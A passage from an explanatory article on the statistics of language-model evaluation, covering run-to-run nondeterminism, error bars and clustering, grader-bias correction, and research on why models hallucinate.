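or 9.1 points. So on this test, the model's score at temperature zero was about as unsteady as 30 coin flips. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model varied by only about one point, even though its text differed between configurations on 99.6% of them. The two DeepSeek models reason at length before answering, which gives a near-tie more chances to occur, and they varied more than the other two on both tests.

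FP32 removes nearly all of the variation but roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues recommend it for anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero. If enough computing power is available, they prefer to average many runs sampled at a higher temperature, which can give a steadier error rate than a single run at temperature zero. On AIME'24, the average of 64 sampled runs in BF16 had a standard deviation of less than one point across configurations for every model.

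Studies that isolate one cause of variation find small effects on scores. Xin and colleagues changed only the load on an SGLang server and got a different answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. *Same Request, Different Answer* compared answers generated with and without caching on similar problems. In 1,300 comparisons, caching turned 13 wrong answers into right ones and 7 right answers into wrong ones, so it changed which questions the models got wrong, but the small difference in error rate could easily be due to chance.

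*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) reported larger differences in older models. It ran five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero. On some tasks the best and worst runs differed by up to 15 percentage points. The abstract also mentions a gap of up to 70 points, but this compares two constructed scores rather than two actual runs. The best-case score counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst-case score counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong.

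The gap between those two cases is the share of questions that a model answered correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o scored 88% in the best case and 44% in the worst. It was right every time on 44 questions, wrong every time on 12, and inconsistent on the other 44, so for the inconsistent ones q(x) was between 0 and 1 even at temperature zero. Atil and colleagues used models hosted by other companies and could only guess at the cause. But when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its answers were identical every time, which fits the later explanation.

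### Repeatable is not the same as reliable

Batch-invariant kernels make a model's answers repeatable, so the same prompt and settings always produce the same answer, but they don't make the model reliable, which would require its answers to a prompt to be nearly always right. If Qwen3-235B had said Feynman was born in Boston when run with these kernels, all 1,000 of its answers would have been identical and included that mistake.

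Suppose a right and a wrong token are almost tied, and the traffic on an ordinary server makes the model produce the wrong one 40% of the time, so q(x) is 0.4. If the operator fixes the order of addition, q(x) becomes either 0 or 1, depending on how the sums round in that order. The fixed order is not necessarily more accurate than the others. Over many prompts, some of these unstable answers will become consistently right and others consistently wrong, so there is no reason to expect the error rate to fall.

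Repeatable outputs let a tester rule out a change in server load as the cause when a score changes after a model update. But on a server with repeatable outputs, running the same test a second time adds no information about the error rate, on these prompts or any others.

Output can be repeatable at temperatures above zero. The example in vLLM's guide uses a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed, the number that starts the random number generator. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the randomness of sampling, while batch-invariant kernels deal with differences in the arithmetic. With both in place, the server returns the same random draw every time. A different seed could give a different answer, so repeating the test with one seed doesn't show how often the model is wrong.

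Repeatability also does not carry over to a changed prompt, however small the change. Cooper and colleagues found this by accident while comparing GPUs. The standard template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date before the user's question. When a set of tests ran past midnight, outputs differed on up to 37.6% of prompts that would otherwise have matched. This affected both their corrected system and the ordinary one. They had to hold the date constant to compare the GPUs, since a prompt with a new date is a different prompt with its own q(x).

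## What error bars on a test score cover

Suppose a tester draws 500 questions at random from a large pool, samples one answer to each, and finds that 120 answers, or 24%, are wrong. Another 500 questions from the pool would probably give a slightly different percentage, and so would a second run on the same 500. Error bars show how far the percentage could plausibly move. Some cover both sources of variation and some cover only one, and the usual formulas don't account for grading mistakes.

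### Question variance and run variance

Give each answer a score e of 1 if the grader rejects it and 0 if not. The measured error rate is the mean of the 500 scores. A score that equals 1 with probability R has variance R(1 − R), and the mean of n independent scores has 1/n of the variance of one score. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the measured rate over many such tests, is therefore

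SE = √(R(1 − R) / n) = √(0.24 × 0.76 / 500) ≈ 0.0191

or 1.91 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from 20.3% to 27.7%.

Both the choice of questions and the model's answers to them contribute to this figure. The law of total variance separates the two contributions:

Var(e) = Var(q(x)) + E[q(x)(1 − q(x))]

The first term is the question variance, which is the variance of q(x) across questions. The second is the run variance, which is the variance between runs of the same question, averaged over questions. They add up to R(1 − R), because the first equals E[q(x)²] − R² and the second equals R − E[q(x)²].

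Suppose the question variance in this test is 0.120 and the run variance is 0.0624, which together make 0.1824, or 0.24 × 0.76. If the tester samples K answers to each question and averages them, only the run variance shrinks:

SE = √((0.120 + 0.0624 / K) / 500)

| Answers per question | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 1.59 |
| unlimited | 1.55 |

Running the test ten times produces 5,000 answers and reduces the standard error by about a sixth, to 1.59 points. One answer to each of 5,000 different questions would reduce it to 0.60 points. A tester who treated the 5,000 answers from the ten runs as independent would wrongly calculate 0.60 points for them too.

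*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller 2024, Anthropic) applied this decomposition to language model tests, and later work usually starts from it. Miller recommends enough runs to make the run variance divided by K much smaller than the question variance, after which further runs reduce the total variance only slightly. For example, if q(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs reduce the total variance by a third and four by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

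How much extra runs help depends on how much of the total variance comes from differences between runs. One run on 500 questions gives a standard error of 1.34 points for both model A and model B, the earlier pair with a 10% error rate. Averaging ten runs reduces it to 0.42 points for model A, whose variance all comes from differences between runs, but leaves it at 1.34 for model B, which misses the same questions every time.

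Real tests differ in the same way. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 models on three benchmarks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's web summary, *New Report*, describes two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some than on others. On questions about logical validity, they were less consistent on each question, and their scores varied less between questions.

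Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the run variance. On a true/false test where q(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature 1, the question variance is 1/12 and the run variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, every q(x) below 0.5 becomes 0 and every q(x) above 0.5 becomes 1. This removes the run variance but raises the question variance to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and extra runs can no longer reduce it. The error rate can also change. If q(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 2/3 at temperature 1, the error rate is 1/3 at that temperature and 1/4 at temperature zero.

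For tests with one-token answers, Miller suggests reading the model's probabilities directly. The tester then knows q(x) exactly for each question, so the run variance is zero without resampling.

### The same questions or questions like them

Some published error bars include only the run variance. For ten runs of the 500 questions, that gives √(0.0624 / 5,000), or 0.35 points, less than a quarter of the full standard error. The smaller figure is correct for accuracy on exactly those 500 questions, which Keller and colleagues call benchmark accuracy. They distinguish it from generalized accuracy, the model's performance on the wider population of similar questions. On the science test GPQA Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

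Most readers want the second quantity, because they will ask their own questions. But *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) lists several benchmarks that report only the variation between runs, including MLE-bench, PaperBench and Terminal-Bench 2.0. OpenAI also resamples the attempts at each problem to compute the intervals in its system cards, and acknowledges there that they can be too narrow.

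Messing recalculated the intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, to also allow for the choice of tasks and of harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, but the recalculated intervals overlapped for all 16.

### Questions that come in groups

The formulas above treat the questions as independent draws. Many tests instead ask several questions about one passage, or repeat one question in several languages. If the passage is hard, the model may get all of its questions wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for questions in the same group:

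SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (eᵢ − R̂)(eⱼ − R̂)

Here R̂ is the measured error rate, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions within a group. When a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together, most of these products are positive and the standard error increases. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three tests.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE, points | Clustered SE, points |
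|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

The 9,622 questions in DROP gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

If each group has m questions and the scores within a group have correlation r, grouping multiplies the variance by roughly 1 + (m − 1)r. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Repeated runs of one question also form a group, with the run-to-run correlation ρ that Bay and Yearick measured. In the 500-question example, ρ is 0.120 / 0.1824, or 0.66. With ten runs, the design effect is about 6.9, which corrects the mistaken standard error from 0.60 points to 1.59.

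Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect of grouping problems by template on GSM-Symbolic, which generates school mathematics problems by filling templates with different details. A small Qwen model answered the problems, and Qiu then drew many samples of 100 problems. When each problem came from a different template, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals were about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

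The effect is weaker when the members of a group have less in common. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, takes its 500 tasks from 12 code repositories, but the repository accounts for only about 3% of the variance in a typical system's results. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks drawn at random.

Clustered methods also need a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu resampled whole groups from the test, the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from earlier results, such as other systems' scores on the same benchmark, and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the concentrated samples,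 this restored coverage to 93% to 98%.

### Comparing two models

To compare two models, Miller recommends giving them the same questions and analysing the difference in score on each question. The variance of that difference is

Var(e₁ − e₂) = Var(e₁) + Var(e₂) − 2 Cov(q₁(x), q₂(x))

If the same questions are hard for both models, the covariance is positive and the standard error falls. Suppose a second model has the same variances as the first on the 500-question test, and the two models' values of q(x) have a correlation of 0.8.

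| Standard error of the difference, points | One run each | Ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each model | 2.70 | 2.25 |
| Same questions for both | 1.86 | 1.10 |

Pairing removes four fifths of the question variance but none of the run variance, so run variance makes up 72% of the variance of the paired difference, compared with about a third for a single score. Repeated runs are therefore far more useful for comparing models than for measuring one model's error rate.

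Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, checked this on real results at Meta, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang calls run variance "prediction noise" and question variance "data noise". In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger. On the mathematics test MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise, so prediction noise accounted for more than 80% of the variance. In a comparison on SWE-bench Verified of two training runs that started from the same model, the standard error from data noise was about one-sixth of that from prediction noise.

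On HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 questions, two models that each score around 50% must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach the usual 5% significance level. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to 2–4 points.

The share of each kind of noise depends on the temperature, as Miller's argument implies. On the code-reasoning test CRUXEval, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was similar at both. Wang did not adjust for grouped questions, so the estimates of data noise may be too low on tests that have them.

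Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a comparison needs. In the worked example, a test with no run variance needs 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. That figure is too high because the example uses 1/9 as the variance of the paired difference, while the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes gives 1/12. The corrected requirement is about 730 questions. Both figures are well above the size of many current benchmarks.

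Pairing does not help a user who wants to know how often one model will be wrong, because the error bar on that model's score still includes the full variance across questions.

### Why the published shares differ

Two other studies attribute very little variance to repeated runs, which seems to contradict Wang. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies (procedures such as sampling several answers or searching through partial solutions) on six tasks, running every configuration 30 times. It divided the variance of individual scores among possible sources in a fixed order, starting with the task and the system, then the difficulty of each question. Repeat effects accounted for 1.2% of the variance in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models.

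These percentages measure only whether one whole run went better than another. The model answers each question separately, so lucky and unlucky answers within a run mostly cancel. If a model gets a question right in one run and wrong in the next, most of that variation is counted in the residual, which was 24.8% for strategies and 26.7% for models. Much of the residual is probably run variance in the sense used here, although Potamitis and colleagues describe it as unexplained. This variation was large enough to affect rankings. On the question-answering test HotpotQA, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of paired runs.

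Messing broke down the variance of a final average over many answers by source. One analysis used 141 model responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark on which language models act as graders, with three graders, five wordings of the grading prompt and eight repetitions. Differences between graders contributed 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses another 16.7%. Repetitions contributed less than 0.5%. They were a large source of variation for a single response, but averaging divides their variance by the total number of gradings, which is in the thousands, while it divides the variance between graders by only three.

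MMLU is multiple-choice, so it does not need a model to grade the answers. On this test, differences between questions within a subject contributed 72.2% of the variance, and the wording of the prompt contributed 2.7%. The figure for wording depends heavily on which wordings count as equivalent. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which did not tell the model to answer with a letter, because many responses were cut off before the answer. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the share for wording to 70%. Brittlebench, a study of reworded test questions, attributes nearly half of the variance in performance to rewording.

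| Study | Variance of what | Where run variance appears |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | the difference between two models on the same questions | usually the largest part |
| Potatmitis and colleagues | individual scores across tasks, systems and questions | mostly in the residual of about 25% |
| Messing | an average over many questions, prompts and repetitions | under 0.5%, after averaging |

The three sets of percentages are therefore compatible, and none of them applies to language models in general. A tester who needs the percentages for a particular test has to run a small pilot that varies the same things as the final test.

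Messing's results also show that ordinary standard errors can be too small when a test uses only one grader and one prompt wording. In the safety analysis and another on political ideology, they were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. More data made the problem worse in a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. The ordinary 95% interval had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but only 78% with 2,000, because it kept narrowing around the result for one grader and one wording, while the target was the average over three graders and five wordings. With only three graders, the variance between graders is itself a rough estimate.

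### Small tests

The usual interval uses 1.96 because, by the central limit theorem, the mean of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution. Miller relies on the theorem for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

They simulated tests with known true accuracies, drawing 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for 80,000 tests in all. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test's own results, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

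The formula's main fault is that it calculates the interval's width from the measured error rate, so the interval is too narrow when that rate is close to 0 or 1. This matters for hallucination rates, which are often low. If the true rate is 1% and the test has 100 questions, there is a 37% chance that the model makes no errors, and the interval then has zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single model. The Wilson interval includes every error rate R for which the observed result lies within 1.96 standard errors, calculated at R instead of at the measured rate. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every error rate as equally likely. After k errors in n questions, the probabilities follow a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the interval takes the middle 95% of it. For one error in 20 questions, the three methods give these results:

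| Method | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Wilson | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Bayesian | 1.2% to 23.8% |

Both alternatives still assume independent questions. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped questions, even clustered standard errors gave poor coverage. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups achieved the right coverage at every test size. They also recommend Bayesian intervals for paired comparisons on small tests. With 100 independent questions, coverage was only 2.5 points too low, a much smaller shortfall than Qiu found for 100 questions from ten templates, so a tester with limited time should check for groups first.

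### When the grader is wrong

Suppose a model's true error rate is 5%, and the grader catches 90% of wrong answers but also rejects 5% of correct ones. The share of answers it rejects is

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925

or 9.25%, and more than half of the rejected answers are correct. With 500 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 6.7% to 11.8% and already excludes the true rate. With 50,000 questions, it runs from 9.0% to 9.5%. Extra questions only make the tester more confident in the wrong number.

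*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the direction of the bias depends on the true error rate. This grader overstates error rates below 33% and understates those above it, so good and bad models look more alike than they are.

If the tester knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 removes the bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in a form suited to error rates:

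R = (p − f) / (s − f)

Here p is the share of answers the grader rejects, s is the share of wrong answers it rejects, f is the share of correct answers it rejects, and R is the true error rate. Solving p = sR + f(1 − R) for R gives R = (p − f) / (s − f). In the example, this is (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05, the true rate. The formula requires a grader that rejects wrong answers more often than correct ones.

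The tester has to estimate s and f from a calibration set, a collection of answers that people have also checked, and this adds uncertainty of its own. Lee and colleagues include it in the variance of the corrected rate:

Var = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − R)² f(1 − f)/m₁ + R² s(1 − s)/m₀] / (s − f)²

The calibration set contains m₁ correct and m₀ wrong answers. With 100 of each and 500 test questions, the standard error of the corrected 5% is 2.9 points. With unlimited test questions it is still 2.4 points, because the last two terms don't depend on n. Lee and colleagues recommend choosing the mix of correct and wrong answers to suit the test. When errors are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from f, so adding correct answers reduces it more than adding wrong ones. Using 180 correct and 20 wrong answers would lower the standard error with unlimited test questions from 2.4 to 1.9 points, with no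 extra labelling.

The correction may fail on new prompts because s and f can change. Suppose the model's true error rate on the new prompts is 5% and the tester reuses the calibration above. If the grader wrongly rejects 7% of correct answers on these prompts, it will reject 11.15% of all answers, and the formula will return 7.2%. If the grader wrongly rejects only 3%, the formula will return 2.8%.

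Lee and colleagues say their method remains unbiased when the test and calibration data have different distributions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that this assumes the grader's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. Fiedler checked this assumption on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table gives s − f for Mistral Large grading answers from two smaller models. A perfect grader would score 1, and one that rejected correct and wrong answers equally often would score 0.

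| Model whose answers it graded | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.38 |

The grader was much worse at biology, particularly with Gemma's answers. The formula divides by s − f, so when s − f is 0.09, a one-point discrepancy in the rejection rate changes the corrected rate by more than ten points. Fiedler also tried using one calibration for both models. In biology, one such comparison ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

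Researchers already use the correction on a large scale. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments made similar points. The study estimated the model's accuracy from 164 pairs and applied the correction to 65,704. It lists as a limitation its assumption that the model is equally accurate across all the pairs.

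An alternative called PPI++ starts from the error rate in the hand-checked answers and uses the grader only to adjust it. In Fiedler's simulations it was more stable with poor graders, but it needs hand-checked answers from each model. Lee and colleagues find that existing alternatives to their method can be biased when the calibration and test data differ. With either approach, it is safest to have people check a sample of the answers to any new set of prompts.

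### Where the questions came from

Even with a perfect grader and the right formula, an interval describes only the population that the questions represent. If a company takes a random sample of last month's customer queries, the interval describes the error rate on all of that month's queries, but next month's queries may differ.

Miller's analysis assumes that a test's questions are drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite collection, which makes the mathematics possible. But many benchmarks were not put together that way. FrontierMath, for example, has about 300 problems, which its developers produced with more than 60 mathematicians. Nobody has a list of the other problems that could have been included, or a rule for deciding which would qualify, so the benchmark's standard error describes how the score would vary across samples from an undefined population.

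A precise score can also come from a test with important gaps. Messing's example is a toxicity benchmark that leaves out coded hate speech. Survey researchers call this coverage error, and a tester cannot detect it by analysing the variance of the questions in the test.

In Qiu's SWE-bench results, a mismatch between sample and population lowered the average score. The target was each system's score on all 500 tasks, and larger repositories contribute more of those tasks. When Qiu gave every eligible repository an equal chance of selection and then drew tasks from the chosen ones, the average score fell 3 to 4 points below the target. The systems and their answers were the same, so the drop came from how often each repository appeared in the sample, which the standard error does not account for.

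## Why some questions draw more false answers than others

A test's error rate depends on its mix of questions because q(x), the chance of a wrong answer to prompt x, varies widely between questions. Some of that variation comes from training. The capital of France appears in thousands of training documents, while a private person's birthday appears in one or none. Some also comes from the request, since a model will give more false answers when a user asks about a software package that does not exist or tells it to make its best guess.

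### Generating an answer and recognising a valid one

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, before developers train it further to behave as an assistant. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) studied why pretraining leads to false statements even if the text contains none. As an example, they asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

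The journal *Nature* published a revised version of the theory as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It compares generating an answer with an easier task, which is to look at a given answer and decide whether it is valid. Half of the examples in this second task are valid answers from the training text, and half are wrong answers picked at random. Any language model can do the task if it accepts an answer whenever it gives that answer a probability above 1/K, where K is the number of plausible wrong answers. For a birthday, K is 364. (If prompts differ in this number, K is the smallest.)

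Let m be the share of examples that the model misclassifies in this way. The theorem then says

R ≥ 2m − k/K − δ

where R is the error rate when the model generates answers and k is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own answers have a probability above 1/K and how often the answers in the training text do.

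The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to misclassify an answer. If the model accepts a wrong answer, it outputs that answer with probability above 1/K. The same answer has a weight of at most 1/(2K) in the classification task, because the K wrong answers share half the weight there. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate R as to the misclassification rate m. If the model rejects a valid answer, it outputs that answer with probability 1/K or less. A calibrated model produces such low-probability answers as often as they occur in the training text, but at most k/K of its output can be valid answers of this kind, so the rest of its low-probability answers must be wrong.

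Suppose a model has no information about some people's birthdays and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the correct ones, and m is 0.5. Nothing lies above the threshold in either the model's output or the training text, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's true error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

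In the theorem, R is the average of q(x) over a distribution of prompts, so the theorem sets a minimum for that average but not for any particular question. It assumes that the training examples follow the same prompt distribution as the later questions. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect even more errors where it fails, but they do not prove that.

### Facts that appear only once in training

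A model can work out the spelling of a new plural from other plurals, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the training data alone. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that the data answers exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99%,

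R ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

They summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of all birthday facts wrong. That is the limit for very large amounts of data. With 100 million birthday statements and δ = 0, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With one million statements, it is only about 8%.

The argument uses the facts that the model saw once to estimate how many it never saw, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. It doesn't assume that the model forgets the facts it saw once. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large sample are about people who appear only once, then about 20% of further questions from the same source will be about people who don't appear in the sample at all. A calibrated model can only guess on those questions. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model achieves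 an error rate of about sr (20% in this example), so the bound can't be much higher.

The 20% applies to questions that mention people in the same proportions as the training text. Such a model will make hardly any errors on questions about Einstein and other celebrities, but it will answer nearly every question about names from unpublished parish records incorrectly. Country capitals appear so often in training text that their singleton rate is close to zero, so the bound doesn't imply any errors on them.

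The proof makes several simplifying assumptions besides the matching prompts: every statement in the training data is true, every question has one correct answer, there is only one way to write that answer, and facts are independent, so knowing one gives no clue to another.

Models also make errors that have nothing to do with rare facts. Researchers mention their publications in many places, so few references should appear only once in the training data, but models have often invented references. Models can also miscount letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. They attribute this to models representing text as tokens instead of letters. The miscount persisted across runs, unlike the three birthdays, which were scattered guesses that a second run would expose.

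### What the theory leaves open about models that abstain

A model that always answers "I don't know" is never wrong, but this does not contradict the theorem, because such a model is badly calibrated. If the training text always gives a date, δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. Pretraining keeps δ small, since a model with a large δ could reduce its training loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Later training does not keep δ small, and Kalai and colleagues say that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense. The bound therefore sets no minimum error rate for the assistants people use.

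Kalai and colleagues, three of whom were current or former OpenAI employees, offer a separate explanation for why assistants still guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help. Only one of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. This argument is about what developers reward, and confirming it would require evidence from training runs.

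The experiments show that a model can guess or abstain on request. For the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, the researchers added a line saying that only fully correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Adding one instruction nearly quadrupled the error rate for the same model on the same questions. The error rate of o4-mini, an older model that already answered nearly every question, rose much less, from 76.8% to 79.3%.

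Kalai and colleagues also had four models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Their published scores imply that the share of wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. The share of correct answers also fell, by 10 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 7 for GPT-5. About two thirds of these two models' wrong answers on obscure facts therefore changed when the model answered again, as one would expect of guesses, and the other third stayed the same.

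### False premises and invented names

The singleton bound assumes that every question has a correct answer, but a question with a false premise has none, and the model has to say so. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some named a package that did not exist, and others asked for an algorithm that mathematicians have proved impossible. They gave 17 open-weight models these requests and 91 similar ones that had a solution.

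The models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. Most of the rest were sound answers, such as code that used the real package after correcting a misspelling. On the solvable requests, the models hallucinated 5% of the time, and only one of 1,547 responses was an unjustified refusal. Results varied widely across the 24 subcategories of impossible request, and some of them are shown here.

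| What the request contained | Hallucination rate, all models |
|---|---|
| invented JavaScript package (npm) | 94% |
| invented Rust package | 87% |
| invented C header file | 76% |
| invented Python package | 63% |
| impossible speed, security or machine-learning claim | 42% |
| invented Java interface | 33% |
| misspelled name of a real package | 14% |
| well-known problem with a changed condition | 5% |

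The 54% is an average over the mix of requests Dasu and colleagues happened to write. A tester who knows the rate for each type of request can recalculate the average for another mix.

Larger models did much better on theoretical impossibilities, where the rate of false answers fell from 84% for models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32% for those with at least 80 billion. For invented packages and other plausible names, it fell only from 88% to 61%. This fits the theory of arbitrary facts. Textbooks repeatedly explain why certain algorithms can't exist, but nothing in the name "dotenv-vault-lite" shows that no such package exists. Sixteen of the 17 models accepted that name. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest, supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. Attackers can exploit such errors by publishing malicious code under a name that models invent.

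Differences between prompts explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, more than twice the 15% explained by differences between models. Thirty-three prompts each drew false answers from at least 16 models, while ten drew none from any model. Dasu and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so these figures do not show which errors were persistent and which were due to chance.

The grading rule also affects the 54%. The grader, Claude Opus 4.6, counted a response as a hallucination even if the model warned that a package might not exist before writing code for it. Such responses made up about a fifth of the total. The grader agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138 responses.

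### Routine requests, short answers and confident users

Dasu and colleagues put each task into one of ten frames. The hallucination rate was 64% when the prompt asked for an example "for our internal docs". It was 44% for a quick query and 43% for a learner's request, the two frames that sounded like a person asking a question. The gap is 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 34. Frames that added pressure, such as a deadline or a request from a manager, had rates in between. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models are more compliant when a task sounds like approved, routine work.

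The interval is wide because the comparison uses 23 prompts in the documentation frame and 62 in the other two. Each task appeared in only one frame, so one group may have had harder tasks. Adjusting for each subcategory's average rate didn't change the order of the frames, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Giving every task to every model in all ten frames would have settled the question. These frames also change the apparent purpose of a request, unlike a paraphrase that keeps its meaning.

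Giskard, a French company that tests AI systems, examined two other features of a request in its 2025 benchmark Phare. In the most affected models, an instruction to keep answers short reduced resistance to hallucination by 20%, and stating a false claim with great confidence, rather than neutrally, reduced their tendency to correct it by 15%. Length probably matters because accepting a false premise takes fewer words than explaining what is wrong with it. A company that adds "be brief" to every prompt may therefore see more errors than the same model made in a test without that instruction.

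### Natural, provoked and synthetic errors

Testers need examples of hallucinations to study, but a good model may produce few in ordinary use. In *Mycelium*, a study of hallucination benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) sort the ways of obtaining examples into three groups.

Natural errors are mistakes that a model makes on the intended kind of task. Provoked errors, which Belikova and Rykov call semi-natural, are also a model's own mistakes, but the tester has chosen conditions that make them likely. The benchmark PsiloQA, for instance, withheld the text that a model needed to answer each question, and HaluEval-Wild selected real user queries that were likely to lead to errors. Synthetic errors are ones that the tester creates, for example by changing a date in a correct text.

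The impossible programming requests are a clear example of prompts that provoke false answers. The prompts in OpenAI's set of conversations that users had flagged for factual errors also belong in this group, because they were selected for past failures.

A rate on provoked errors does not show how often errors occur in ordinary use, because it leaves out how often the provoking condition occurs. If a share s of requests contains the condition, the overall error rate is

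R = s × (rate with the condition) + (1 − s) × (rate without it)

Suppose a company's programmers get false answers at the same rates as in the code benchmark, 54% on impossible requests and 5% on solvable ones. If 1% of their requests are impossible, the overall rate is 5.5%. If 20% are, it is 14.8%. The benchmark can't show what share of the company's requests are impossible, because Dasu and colleagues decided how many impossible requests to write. The 5% rate may not apply to the company's solvable requests either, since they made the benchmark's solvable requests by editing the impossible ones.

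Provoked errors are still useful for finding weaknesses and for comparing models under the same stress. Synthetic errors are further from ordinary use, because the tester alone decides how often they occur and their form may reflect how the tester made them.

### A Korean financial service in use

*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected errors on Korean financial questions in three ways, which makes the effect of the method easy to see. In each case, the model was supposed to answer from documents a search had retrieved.

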